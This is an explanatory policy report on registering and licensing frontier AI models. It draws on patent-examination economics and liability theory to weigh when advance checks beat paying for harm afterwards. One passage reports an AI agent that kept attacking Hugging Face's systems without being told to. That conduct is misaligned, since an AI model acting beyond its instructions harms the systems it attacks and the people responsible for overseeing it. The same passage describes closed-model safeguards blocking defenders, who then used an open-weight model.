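# Mandatory registration and licensing of frontier AI models and components

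## What registration and licensing mean, and what they cover

Registration and licensing are legal duties that a government can place on a risky activity before it causes harm. Governments already use one or both for aircraft, drugs, banks, pesticides and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed them for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and for the chips and other components used to make them.

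Registration is a duty to tell an authority that an item or its developer exists and to file specified information about it, without needing permission. Licensing bans an activity unless an authority has permitted it. The authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it.

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, distinguished registration from licensing for occupations such as barbering and medicine. A register, as he defined it, accepts anyone willing to be listed. In his example, a city lists its taxi drivers and gives each a number to display in the cab, so that a passenger who is robbed can identify the driver by remembering the number. The city does not check whether drivers are honest. Under licensing, drivers would have to pass a test first, and anyone who drove without a licence would be fined or jailed. Under certification, which Friedman placed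 between the two, the state vouches for people who pass a test, such as certified public accountants, and lets everyone else do the same work without the title.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, apply the same split to AI. They compare registration to ticking a box, and say it lets the government watch a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong. Licensing requires official review and deliberation before an otherwise illegal activity can start. It usually imposes continuing duties too, and has long done so. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) gives the example of an English act of 1552 that required alehouses to have licences, to control disorder among their customers.

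If the authority can refuse a filing that is complete, truthful and on time, the regime is licensing, whatever the statute calls it. The existence of a ban doesn't distinguish licensing from registration, because most proposals for AI registers would also outlaw the use of an unregistered model.

### One developer under each regime

Suppose a company called Tern rents a large number of AI chips in January, trains a new model on them from February to April, and plans to release it in June. Depending on the rules, an official with concerns about the model may be able to do very little, or she may be able to require information about it, inspect it, impose conditions or, at most, refuse permission.

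Under a duty of public disclosure, Tern publishes a document in June for customers, journalists and researchers that describes the model and the tests Tern ran on it. The official can take action against Tern if the document is false or incomplete, but she has no authority over the model.

A registration filing goes to the government, and it can come much earlier. Tern tells the authority who it is and what it is training. Most AI proposals would add the model's size and design, the training process and the training data. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the relevant condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Developers book their computing power well ahead, as Mishcon de Reya's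 *Recital 112* explains, so the two weeks can begin before the model is finished. Tern might have to file in January, and it faces a penalty if it files late. If it files properly and the official is alarmed by what she reads, the register gives her no power to stop anything. She can call Tern, which she might not have known to do without the register, open an inquiry under some other law, or warn other agencies.

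In an audit, an outside examiner from the government or a private firm gets access to Tern's records in May, and perhaps to the model, and checks them against a standard. Registration relies on what Tern reports, and an audit is a way to find out whether those reports are true. Other rules determine what happens after a bad report. Voluntary testing is similar in that government scientists probe the model in May, but Tern chose to hand it over and can decline next time, and the scientists' findings are only advisory.

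Governments can also impose conditions without requiring developers to apply for permission. A law might require Tern to guard its model against theft and report serious accidents, with a regulator that fines it for failures. Tern could still release the model in June without waiting for approval. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) treats this as a step below licensing, since the penalty comes after the breach.

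Under licensing, Tern has to wait for the authority's approval. If the licence covers release, Tern applies in April with its test results, and the authority can grant the application, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as keeping the model's inner workings unpublished or continuously monitoring for misuse. The June release may be delayed until September or never happen. If the licence covers development, Tern applies in January, before training starts, and the authority examines its security and risk assessments because there is no model yet to examine. In either case, the authority can revoke the licence if Tern breaks its terms.

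Under a liability regime, by contrast, Tern releases the model in June without filing anything or asking permission. If the model causes serious harm, the people it injured can sue, and a court may make Tern pay damages. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) argues that licensing is appealing because, for harms that might be severe, a regime that applies only after they have happened may come too late.

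Real regimes combine these tools. The US Food and Drug Administration requires every manufacturer of medical devices to register and list its products, and requires approval before sale for some of the riskier ones. Guha and colleagues note that a disclosure duty would also limit who can build AI, much as a licence does, if complying with it were expensive enough.

### What the duty can attach to

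The law has to define Tern's "model" more specifically than this report has so far. A new AI model starts as a very large set of random numbers with no abilities. Training feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts the numbers a little at a time, until the model can write software or solve mathematics problems. The adjusted numbers are the model's *weights*. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. A model is *open-weight* if its developer has published that file, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it.

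*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard model, in which every weight works on every piece of text, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that make up the training data. The six comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out the corrections. If Tern's model has 400 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A *threshold* is the measurable line above which an item or a developer falls under a duty. If a law set the line at 10²⁵ FLOP, Tern would be over it, and could work that out in January with a pocket calculator.

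*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or change its behaviour. It costs far less than the original training, and people other than the developer can do it if they have the weights. This complicates any duty that depends on what a model can do. Guha and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, better prompts or a connection to other software can bring a model above a capability threshold that it was below when officials checked.

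Lawmakers can put the duty in several places, including on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Tern would then have one relationship with the authority, however many models it trained.

A duty on the training run applies earliest, when planned compute is almost the only thing anyone can measure. A duty on the finished model lets officials test it. A duty on release is closest to how governments regulate medicines, which companies can develop in the laboratory but cannot sell without approval. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that controlling release is enough for the most dangerous models. Thieves could steal a model before release, developers use models internally for months, and some models may never go on general sale.

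Finally, the duty can fall on a *component*, a separable part of an AI system or of its production. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) split AI into compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Chips, whole computing clusters and the software that turns a model into an agent are components too. The holder of a component is often a different company from the developer, which gives the authority a second company to regulate. Smith gives the example of Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI has used for training. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers.

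### Cases that strain the definitions

Some authorities can remove a company from their register. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its shares. Whether such a scheme is still registration depends on the grounds for removal. If an authority can remove Tern only for false or missing filings, and must reinstate it once the filings are in order, the scheme is still registration and removal is a penalty for bad paperwork. If the authority can also remove Tern because it thinks the model is dangerous, Tern holds a licence that the authority grants automatically and can withdraw at its discretion. Friedman warned that registration tends to be a first step towards licensing, and a short amendment to the grounds for removal would be enough to turn a register into a licensing scheme.

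Pesticide registration in the United States is more plainly a form of licensing. Companies "register" pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product, so even a complete and honest filing can fail. US administrative law also blurs the distinction between the two terms. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, defines "license" to include a registration, along with permits, certificates and any "other form of permission".

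Now suppose Tern must notify the authority and then wait 30 days before release. Release is illegal during those 30 days, which resembles licensing, but the ban expires automatically. If the authority must go to court to keep the model off the market after day 30, the regime is registration with a delay that gives officials time to prepare a case. If the authority can block release by objecting, or can keep restarting the clock, the regime is licensing, with permission granted unless the authority objects. The EU notification requirement has no such wait. A developer can submit arguments against the "systemic risk" label with its filing, as the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains, but those arguments are about which duties apply, not whether the developer may release the model.

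The hardest case is a review that is voluntary on paper. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, but expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* therefore says the order stops short of a formal licence. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models away from the public, and OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. Think tanks on the left and the right both call the result de facto licensing: the Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, and the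 Foundation for American Innovation (2026), in *What Should Be Done*.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair name for this arrangement, and probably an accurate description of how it works in practice. A developer can cooperate fully, be told "not yet", and have good reason to fear the consequences of releasing the model anyway. But no statute makes the release illegal, and the arrangement has few of the procedures that normally accompany a power to refuse. The government has not published the framework, so a company that is refused cannot point to the standard it supposedly failed.

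### Where the proposals came from

The current debate became prominent in the US Senate in 2023. At a hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to set up an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Senator Lindsey Graham backed the idea at the same hearing, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). In testimony quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed a licensing regime.

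Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then put forward a framework that combined the two duties. Companies would register "sophisticated general-purpose" models with an independent oversight body and would need a licence from it to deploy them. The conditions included risk management, testing before deployment, control over data and accident reporting. Hawley's version of the licence might have been fairly light, since he told Axios in 2023 that he had in mind something more like disclosure, with some guardrails, and did not want a regime that only the largest companies could satisfy.

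AI companies disagreed about licensing. IBM warned that it would be "an enormous obstacle", and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators in each sector. Stability AI, a smaller developer, feared a threshold that would let a handful of firms carry on while shutting out most others. Microsoft wanted licences only for a small number of very advanced models, and wanted the law to leave the rest of the "rich ecosystem" of AI models alone. It proposed using computing power to identify the advanced models until someone found a better measure.

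Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, held more than 120,000 of them by Guha and colleagues' count, and a regulator that required every one to be registered could have more paperwork than it could handle. Microsoft's plan is based on the assumption that nearly all of these models matter little, that a few matter a great deal, and that an official can tell which are which before the harm is done. If that is right, a regulator still has to decide who should have to register and who should have to ask permission.

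## How value and danger are spread across AI models and components

Statisticians call the spread that Microsoft assumed a *skewed distribution*, meaning that a small share of the items accounts for most of the total. Wealth is spread this way. By contrast, the tallest tenth of adults account for only slightly more than a tenth of everyone's combined height.

Suppose there are 100 AI models on the market. One earns $900 million a year, nine earn $10 million each, and the other ninety earn $100,000 each. The top model earns 90% of the $999 million total. The average is just under $10 million, about a hundred times what a typical model earns.

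An official who doesn't know these figures might estimate the average by picking ten models at random. Nine times in ten she will miss Tern's model and get an estimate of around $1 million, and one time in ten she will include it and get around $91 million. Her estimate will almost never be close to the true average. Usually it will be far too low, and she won't be able to tell that from her sample.

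### Returns on inventions

Returns from inventions are skewed too. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on what companies and universities earned from inventions and innovations. The top 10% in each dataset accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns.

A companion paper by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, gives the breakdown. Patent royalties at six American research universities were the most skewed, with 91.5% to 93% going to the top tenth, depending on the year. The top tenth's share was 88% for 772 German patents, about 60% for two sets of venture-capital investments, and 48% to 55% for new drugs. The German figure probably understates the skew among patents in general, because the sample included only patents whose owners had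 paid to renew them for the full term, which excluded most of the worthless ones.

A bigger sample may not solve the official's problem. Scherer and colleagues described the top of each distribution with the formula

N = k ÷ Vᵃ,

where N is the number of inventions worth at least V, k sets the scale, and a measures how quickly inventions become rarer as value rises. For the universities' most valuable patents, a was about 0.65. At that rate, inventions worth ten times as much are only about 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in value adds more than twice as much to the total as the step below it. A larger sample reaches further up, and its average keeps climbing instead of settling. This happens whenever a is below 1, as it was at the top of every dataset except the drugs. A different curve, the log-normal, fitted most of the data better over the whole range. Its average does settle,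 though it can take a very large sample.

In the same paper, Scherer and colleagues followed 110 technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986, and calculated what $1,000 set aside for each would have become by the end of 1995. The total was about $535,000, 7% more than the same money would have made in the Nasdaq share index. They had believed their list was complete, but they had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 grew to almost $130,000. Adding Microsoft raises the lead over the index from 7% to 31%.

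Scherer and Harhoff concluded that nobody should judge a technology programme harshly because many of its projects fail. They argued that the few large successes are what count, and that a funder often has to back a sizeable number of projects to be fairly confident of getting one. Even then, the total return is risky because it depends on a handful of projects. In separate work on parallel research projects, Scherer found that when outcomes are skewed, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each attempt rises. A licence adds to that cost, so it would probably reduce both the number of attempts and the chance of an outstanding success.

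This advice applies only partly to AI. Tolerating many failures makes sense when the losses are small, and a failed invention usually loses only what its backers spent on it. An AI model that goes badly wrong can hurt people who had nothing to do with it, and the damage can far exceed the development budget.

### How concentrated AI is

Estimates of AI assistants' market shares depend heavily on what is counted. The analytics firm Similarweb put ChatGPT at 56.4% of worldwide web visits to AI assistants in September 2026, Gemini at 25.0% and Claude at 9.6%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Those figures cover only visits through a browser. The marketing agency Graphite also used Similarweb's data but included mobile apps, and got 81.4% for ChatGPT, 6.8% for Claude and 5% for Gemini for July to September, according to the Russian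 news report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Neither count includes businesses that connect their own software to a model, and both count products, which can each run on several models.

Downloads from Hugging Face are even more lopsided. By August 2026 the site held 2.96 million public repositories, each normally containing one model's files. The top 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and about 86% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) examined 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and above a minimum file size, and found that only 7% had two or more "likes" from users.

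Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used more careful data, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. They found that 2,875 of 1.88 million models accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) credited that 49.6% to the top 200 models, apparently by mistake, since the 2,875 are all the models that made the top 200 in at least one week. Concentration fell after 2022, when hobbyists began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion in large numbers, and rose again in 2025 as the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models became popular.

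The most downloaded models, however, are mostly small and old. The top one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the top 3,000 models in a July 2026 snapshot in Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Much of this traffic is automatic. Longpre and colleagues mention one popular program that fetches a little-used model whenever its developers run their tests. Downloads can also understate the use of large models, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Download counts are therefore a poor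 guide to which models to license.

How value and danger appear to be distributed also depends on what a law counts as one model. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba says that its Qwen family includes more than 460 models, that other people have made over 300,000 variants of them, and that the family was downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. A law could count Qwen as one model, as 460 or as 300,000.

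Value looks more evenly spread when measured by the amount of text that models process. At OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many developers' models, DeepSeek V4 Flash led in June 2026 with 18.4 trillion tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came sixth with 9 trillion, behind five open-weight models, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). But people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly don't go through OpenRouter, so its ranking leaves out some of the world's largest services.

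Revenue goes overwhelmingly to closed models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. The comparison is rough because the usage figure appears to be a share of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). The figures also compare open and closed models as groups, so they don't show what any single model earns. Revenue also excludes the value users get without paying. Korinek and Vipra point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that giving away a trained model provides the greatest possible benefit to its users but may earn its developer nothing.

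Laws usually set thresholds by training compute, and the best public evidence of how it is spread across models is a count of large models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 3,000 models in September 2025, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP by June of that year. Thirty models at 10²⁵ FLOP use as much compute as 3,000 models at 10²³ FLOP, so the top 1% probably accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI says its most reliable compute estimates are accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative to within a factor of thirty. Compute also costs money, so the amount used reflects what a developer hoped a model would be worth.

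Value in AI does seem to be skewed, and Microsoft was probably right about that part. But each of these measures would give a regulator a different list of important models, and each list would go out of date. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear technical lead over every rival, but by November 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models that beat the original GPT-4.

### Where the danger lies

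Danger is much harder to measure. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, notes that data are scarce and offers a theoretical model instead. In this model, some property of an AI system, such as the computing power behind it, varies at random. The system does no harm until that property passes a critical level, when it jumps into a new state and can do enormous harm. If the model is right, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that some system passes the critical level, and a regulator can ignore every system below it.

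Perrier assumes that the line exists, without evidence that real AI systems have one. The result also depends on harm becoming huge as soon as a system crosses it. In Perrier's worked example, harm starts at zero and grows from there, so a system would have to go well past the line to cause a catastrophe.

One reason to expect severe capabilities to appear first in the strongest models is that small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Imagine an attack on a power company's network that takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the attack 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all the danger of this attack therefore comes from the stronger model, at least until other models catch up.

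Weak models can do a lot of harm through volume when failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. If a weak model's scam emails fool one recipient in 10,000, a criminal who sends 5 million of them gets 500 victims. The price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from around $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Help Net Security. At 500 tokens per email, the cost of generating 5 million emails fell from $50,000 to $1,000. Rarely used models can also be dangerous, because a single user may be enough to cause harm, even if the model has only twelve downloads and barely adds to usage totals.

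Weak components can also combine into a capable system. The model that gets 90% of steps right can be paired with a program that checks each step, catches nine in ten mistakes and makes the model try again. If the checker never rejects good work, each step then comes out right about 98.9% of the time, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from one in 38,000 to one in three. With the same checker, the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time. It is still more dangerous, but its advantage has shrunk from about 14,000-fold to less than threefold.

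Real attacks are more complicated than this, and a checker that good may not exist for most of them. Still, Mozilla reports that changing the software around a model can affect performance more than switching models. A register that lists only models would not cover that software.

If the most serious harms require long chains of skilled work, they seem likely to be concentrated in the strongest models, at least for a while. Fraud and other high-volume harms probably aren't concentrated there.

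### Four ways value and danger can line up

Suppose an authority has enough staff to license ten of 1,000 models and, optimistically, knows which are the most dangerous and licenses those. If value or danger is concentrated, ten models hold 90% of it, whereas if it is spread evenly, any ten hold 1%.

| Value | Danger | Share of danger under licence | Share of value under licence |
|---|---|---|---|
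| Concentrated | Concentrated in the same ten models | 90% | 90% |
| Concentrated | Concentrated in ten other models | 90% | 0.1% |
| Concentrated | Spread out | 1% | 0.1% to 90%, depending on which ten |
| Spread out | Spread out | 1% | 1% |

If the same ten models account for most of the value and most of the danger, the government could learn about nearly everything that matters from a short register. Licensing those models would also cover most of the danger, but every refusal or delay would risk losing a lot of value. The leading closed models may come close to this pattern for harms like the network attack.

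A licence looks best when the danger is in ten other models, because the authority can be strict with them and lose almost nothing. An obscure model trained on data about toxins might be an example. The difficulty is finding it. A register based on revenue or number of users would list the wrong ten models, and one based on training compute might too. The authority would need to ask what each model can do and what its developer trained it on. (If danger is concentrated and value is spread out, the result is similar: the licence covers 90% of the danger and 1% of the value.)

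Fraud may belong in the third row, where value is concentrated and danger isn't. Licensing ten models would cover only 1% of the danger, and the authority would have to license 500 to cover half. It might be tempted to pick the ten best-known models, which would also put 90% of the value under licence. A register of all 1,000 could help investigators trace a model after a crime, though registering every model on Hugging Face would mean registering millions of repositories. The government might do better to pursue the fraudsters, or to look for a component that all the models depend on.

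When neither value nor danger is concentrated in a few models, no small group of models is worth licensing. A register would still help somewhat with tracing, if filing were cheap enough. For harms small enough that a developer could pay for them, holding the developer liable afterwards seems better than requiring permission in advance.

One model can belong in several rows, since it might be among the few that can carry out the network attack and also among the thousands that can write scam emails. A licence that makes sense for the first danger may do very little about the second.

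The same abilities can be both useful and dangerous. Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis describes an AI agent that kept up an attack on the company's systems without anyone telling it to, apparently the first such case. When the company's team tried to study the attack code, safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its requests, The AI Wire reports. The team finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A licence condition that barred the release of such a model's weights could have hindered the defenders.

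### Wasted checks and costly mistakes

In the market of 100 models, reviewing the ninety small ones at $200,000 each would be a poor use of money, because it would cost $18 million, twice what they earn together in a year. Reviewing Tern's model and the nine middling ones would cost $2 million, and those ten earn $990 million a year. An old argument about how carefully patent offices should examine applications relies on a similar calculation.

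But the skew that makes most of the checks wasteful also makes a mistake about Tern very expensive. A wrongful refusal blocks a model that would have done no serious harm. If the model is Tern's, the refusal loses $900 million a year in revenue, as much as wrongly refusing 9,000 of the small ones. A missed danger is a model that the authority clears and that goes on to do serious harm. When danger is concentrated, a few missed dangers can do far more harm than the rest, so an authority could decide 99 of 100 applications correctly and still get the only important one wrong.

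The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrates how quickly a decision about one of the few frontier models can affect many users. The US export order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. According to @IT, checking users' nationality in real time was too difficult, so the service became unavailable to everyone, including Americans, and companies that relied on the model lost it without notice. Those companies were harmed whether or not the order was justified.

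Revenue may overstate the loss from a refusal, because customers can switch. In the ratings that Korinek and Vipra examined, the top-ranked model in November 2024 had only about a 55% chance of beating the second-ranked one on a given request. If Tern has a rival that close, refusing Tern's model would cost its customers much less than $900 million. It would also protect the public much less, since anyone who wanted to misuse Tern's model could use the rival's instead.

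## Whether to check every item or only the few that matter

Patent offices have long faced this problem. They receive hundreds of thousands of applications each year, a few of which will turn out to matter a great deal, and they have to decide how many hours to spend on each. Scherer and Harhoff showed how skewed the returns on patents are. Legal scholars have debated for two decades what closer checks would cost and save, and have estimated both in dollars.

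### The case for a quick look

A US patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office are supposed to grant one only if the invention is new and not obvious. Around 2000 they spent an average of 18 hours on each application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's lawyers. They let through a lot of bad patents. When courts ruled on whether a patent was valid, they found it invalid 46% of the time.

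In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) argued against critics who wanted the patent office to spend longer on each application, because most of the extra time would be wasted. He estimated that owners sue over at most 2% of patents and that fewer than 0.2% get to trial. Nobody knew how many patents earned royalties, so he guessed that about 5% led to a lawsuit or a paid licence. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early, although the largest renewal fee was only $2,910. Economists call ignorance rational when finding something out costs more than the knowledge is worth, and Lemley thought this described the patent office quite well.

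He then estimated the cost of the critics' proposal. Doubling the time to 36 hours would raise the yearly cost of obtaining patents, counting the office's fees and the applicants' lawyers, from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion. He assumed the office would then grant 10% fewer patents, which would cut 10% from the $2.62 billion a year that companies spent on patent lawsuits and licence negotiations. Society would therefore spend an extra $1.52 billion a year to save $262 million.

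Lemley also tried assumptions more favorable to the critics. Even if the extra hours caught every patent that a court would have struck down, they would save only $1.21 billion. Some owners of bad patents demand payments just small enough that companies would rather pay than fight, and he estimated that the extra hours could prevent at most $443 million of those payments. But he tried these changes separately, so the $443 million assumes that examiners weed out only 10% of patents. If they weeded out 46%, the same method would give about $2 billion, and the two savings together would be about twice the cost of the extra hours. This is an extreme case built on an upper limit, but it shows that Lemley's conclusion depends heavily on how many bad patents the extra hours would catch, which he could only guess in 2001.

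He preferred to leave the careful work to the courts, where lawyers and experts may spend thousands of hours on a single patent. He also saw merit in a compromise similar to Japan's system. Inventors would register their inventions without an examination, but would have to request one before enforcing a patent. By requesting examinations, owners would reveal which patents they thought valuable, and examiners could spend much longer on those.

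### What the application data showed

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced Lemley's guesses with estimates from all 3.9 million applications filed between 2001 and 2017. They relied on the fact that examiners get less time per application after each promotion. For inventions in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. The office assigns applications largely at random within each technical group, and Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with their own earlier records, so a change after a promotion probably comes from the reduced time.

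After promotions, examiners searched less and granted more. Applications assigned to a grade 14 examiner were later involved in lawsuits 78% more often than those assigned to a grade 7 examiner. Frakes and Wasserman used these differences to simulate the reform that Lemley had rejected.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
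| Fall in litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly saving | $262 million | $904 million |

Much of the disagreement is about applicants' legal fees. Lemley expected these fees to rise, because examiners with more time would raise more objections. Frakes and Wasserman found that better-prepared examiners needed about 0.56 fewer rounds of argument per application, which would save applicants $301 million a year. The rest of the saving is $491 million from lawsuits and $112 million from challenges heard inside the patent office.

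A reviewer on the legal website Jotwell points out that without the $301 million, the saving falls slightly short of the cost. The reviewer also asks whether the office could find enough new examiners as good as its current ones. But the $904 million leaves out the harm that bad patents do by keeping prices high and discouraging rivals, and including it would strengthen the case for more time. Frakes and Wasserman concluded that the office was "irrationally ignorant". On these figures they are probably right, though their case is weaker than the totals suggest.

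A patent office can also reserve its extra hours for a class of patents it knows to be valuable. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) studied "secondary" drug patents, which cover things like the dose or form of a pill rather than its active ingredient. They estimated that giving examiners 50% more time would save more in litigation than it would cost. They also estimated that one year of such reviews would bring forward cheaper generics by a combined 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. They couldn't say whether the reform would be worthwhile overall, because earlier competition also reduces the reward for inventing new drugs.

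Lemley returned to the question in Tu and Lemley (2022), *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents*. Drug companies handle the applications that later end up in court differently from the start, which suggests that they know early which ones matter. Tu and Lemley would make applicants declare those patents so that the office could examine them more closely. But they doubted that more hours would help much. Examiners who already had extra time for families of similar applications were copying and pasting their old objections. Examiners had found 44 of the 383 earlier documents that courts relied on to strike down drug patents as obvious. Tu and Lemley wanted teams of three senior examiners rather than more hours.

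A regulator of AI models could easily make the same mistake. If it doubles its staff but they copy last year's questions into this year's reviews, it will double its costs and catch very few additional problems.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Lemley's plan works because a patent does most of its damage only after its owner writes a letter or files a lawsuit, which gives the company on the receiving end every reason to check whether the patent is valid. No one has to send such a notice before using a dangerous AI model, so there may be no sign that it can help someone attack a power network until the attack happens.

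Courts can also undo a bad patent, though in cases that reach a final ruling, the ruling comes an average of 8.6 years after the grant. Nobody can recall the weights of an open-weight model once people have copied them. A closed model is more like a patent because it runs only on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can switch it off, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Waiting to see what goes wrong is therefore easier to defend for closed models than for open ones, at least for harms that build up slowly enough for someone to notice.

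Most of the harm from a bad patent is financial, and money can make up for at least some of it, but no payment can compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

These differences all favour checking AI models more carefully than Lemley would check patents, but another favours checking them less. A developer who fails to get a licence can't release the model at all, so its customers go without it, whereas an inventor who fails to get a patent can still sell the invention and loses only the right to stop others from copying it. Lemley assumed for the sake of argument that extra scrutiny would never block a good patent, and admitted that this was unrealistic. Making the same assumption about AI would leave out what may be the greatest harm from extra scrutiny. Wrongly granting a licence and wrongly refusing one both do more harm than the same mistakes with patents, so the patent figures can't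 settle the question for AI, although the method of comparing costs and savings still applies.

### When checking first beats paying afterwards

Leaving bad patents to the courts is similar to the broader policy of relying on liability. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and safety rules that apply beforehand depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

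The reasoning is easiest to follow in the mathematical version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company can spend money on care, which makes an accident less likely. If an accident would do harm h, society is best off when the company minimises

cost of care + chance of an accident × h.

A company that fears only lawsuits will instead minimise

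cost of care + chance of an accident × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues it and y is everything it owns. The term min(h, y) means whichever is smaller, because a court can't collect more than the company has. If q is 1 and y is at least as large as h, the two expressions are identical and liability works perfectly. If not, the company spends too little on care.

Regulators don't know how much harm each company could do, so in Shavell's model they set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell gave an example in which companies could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability works better than the best single standard if each company has $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued. The standard works better if each has $60,000 and a 50% chance.

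Using both a standard and liability was often better still. In the first of those cases, the best rule combined liability with a lower standard than a regulator would need without liability, because the riskier companies would exceed the minimum to avoid being sued.

Shavell's first condition, knowledge, favours liability for frontier developers in some respects and regulation in others. Tern chose its training data, ran its own tests and can see how customers use its model, so it knows more about the model than any official does. Models also differ enormously in how much harm they could do, so a single standard would fit them poorly. Both points favour liability. But a government may know about threats that it can't easily explain to Tern, and Shavell found that the case for regulation is stronger when the regulator knows of a risk that companies underestimate. Tern may also be too optimistic.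 Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful AI developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a pattern known as the winner's curse.

A company's inability to pay is a more serious problem. Suppose Tern owns $10 billion and its model does $100 billion of damage. Tern can pay for at most a tenth of it, and the threat of being sued for the other $90 billion gives it no reason to be more careful. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Shavell thought that even large firms could be in this position when they faced risks such as a nuclear accident or a widely used drug with harmful side effects.

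The chance of a lawsuit depends on the harm. After a major attack, investigators might trace the model the attackers used, especially if it ran on the developer's own servers. Someone who falls for a scam email probably doesn't know which model wrote it, and may have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. If there were a 50% chance that victims of the $100 billion disaster would sue Tern, its expected payment would be 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 billion. Tern would then make safety decisions as though the disaster were a twentieth of its real size.

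Liability costs less to run than licensing, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, whereas a licensing authority has to review every applicant. That is probably reason enough to rely on liability for the great majority of AI models, which could do only modest harm that their developers could pay for. A few frontier models could do more harm than their developers could pay for, which seems to be a good reason to check at least some things beforehand.

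### Insurance on the nuclear model

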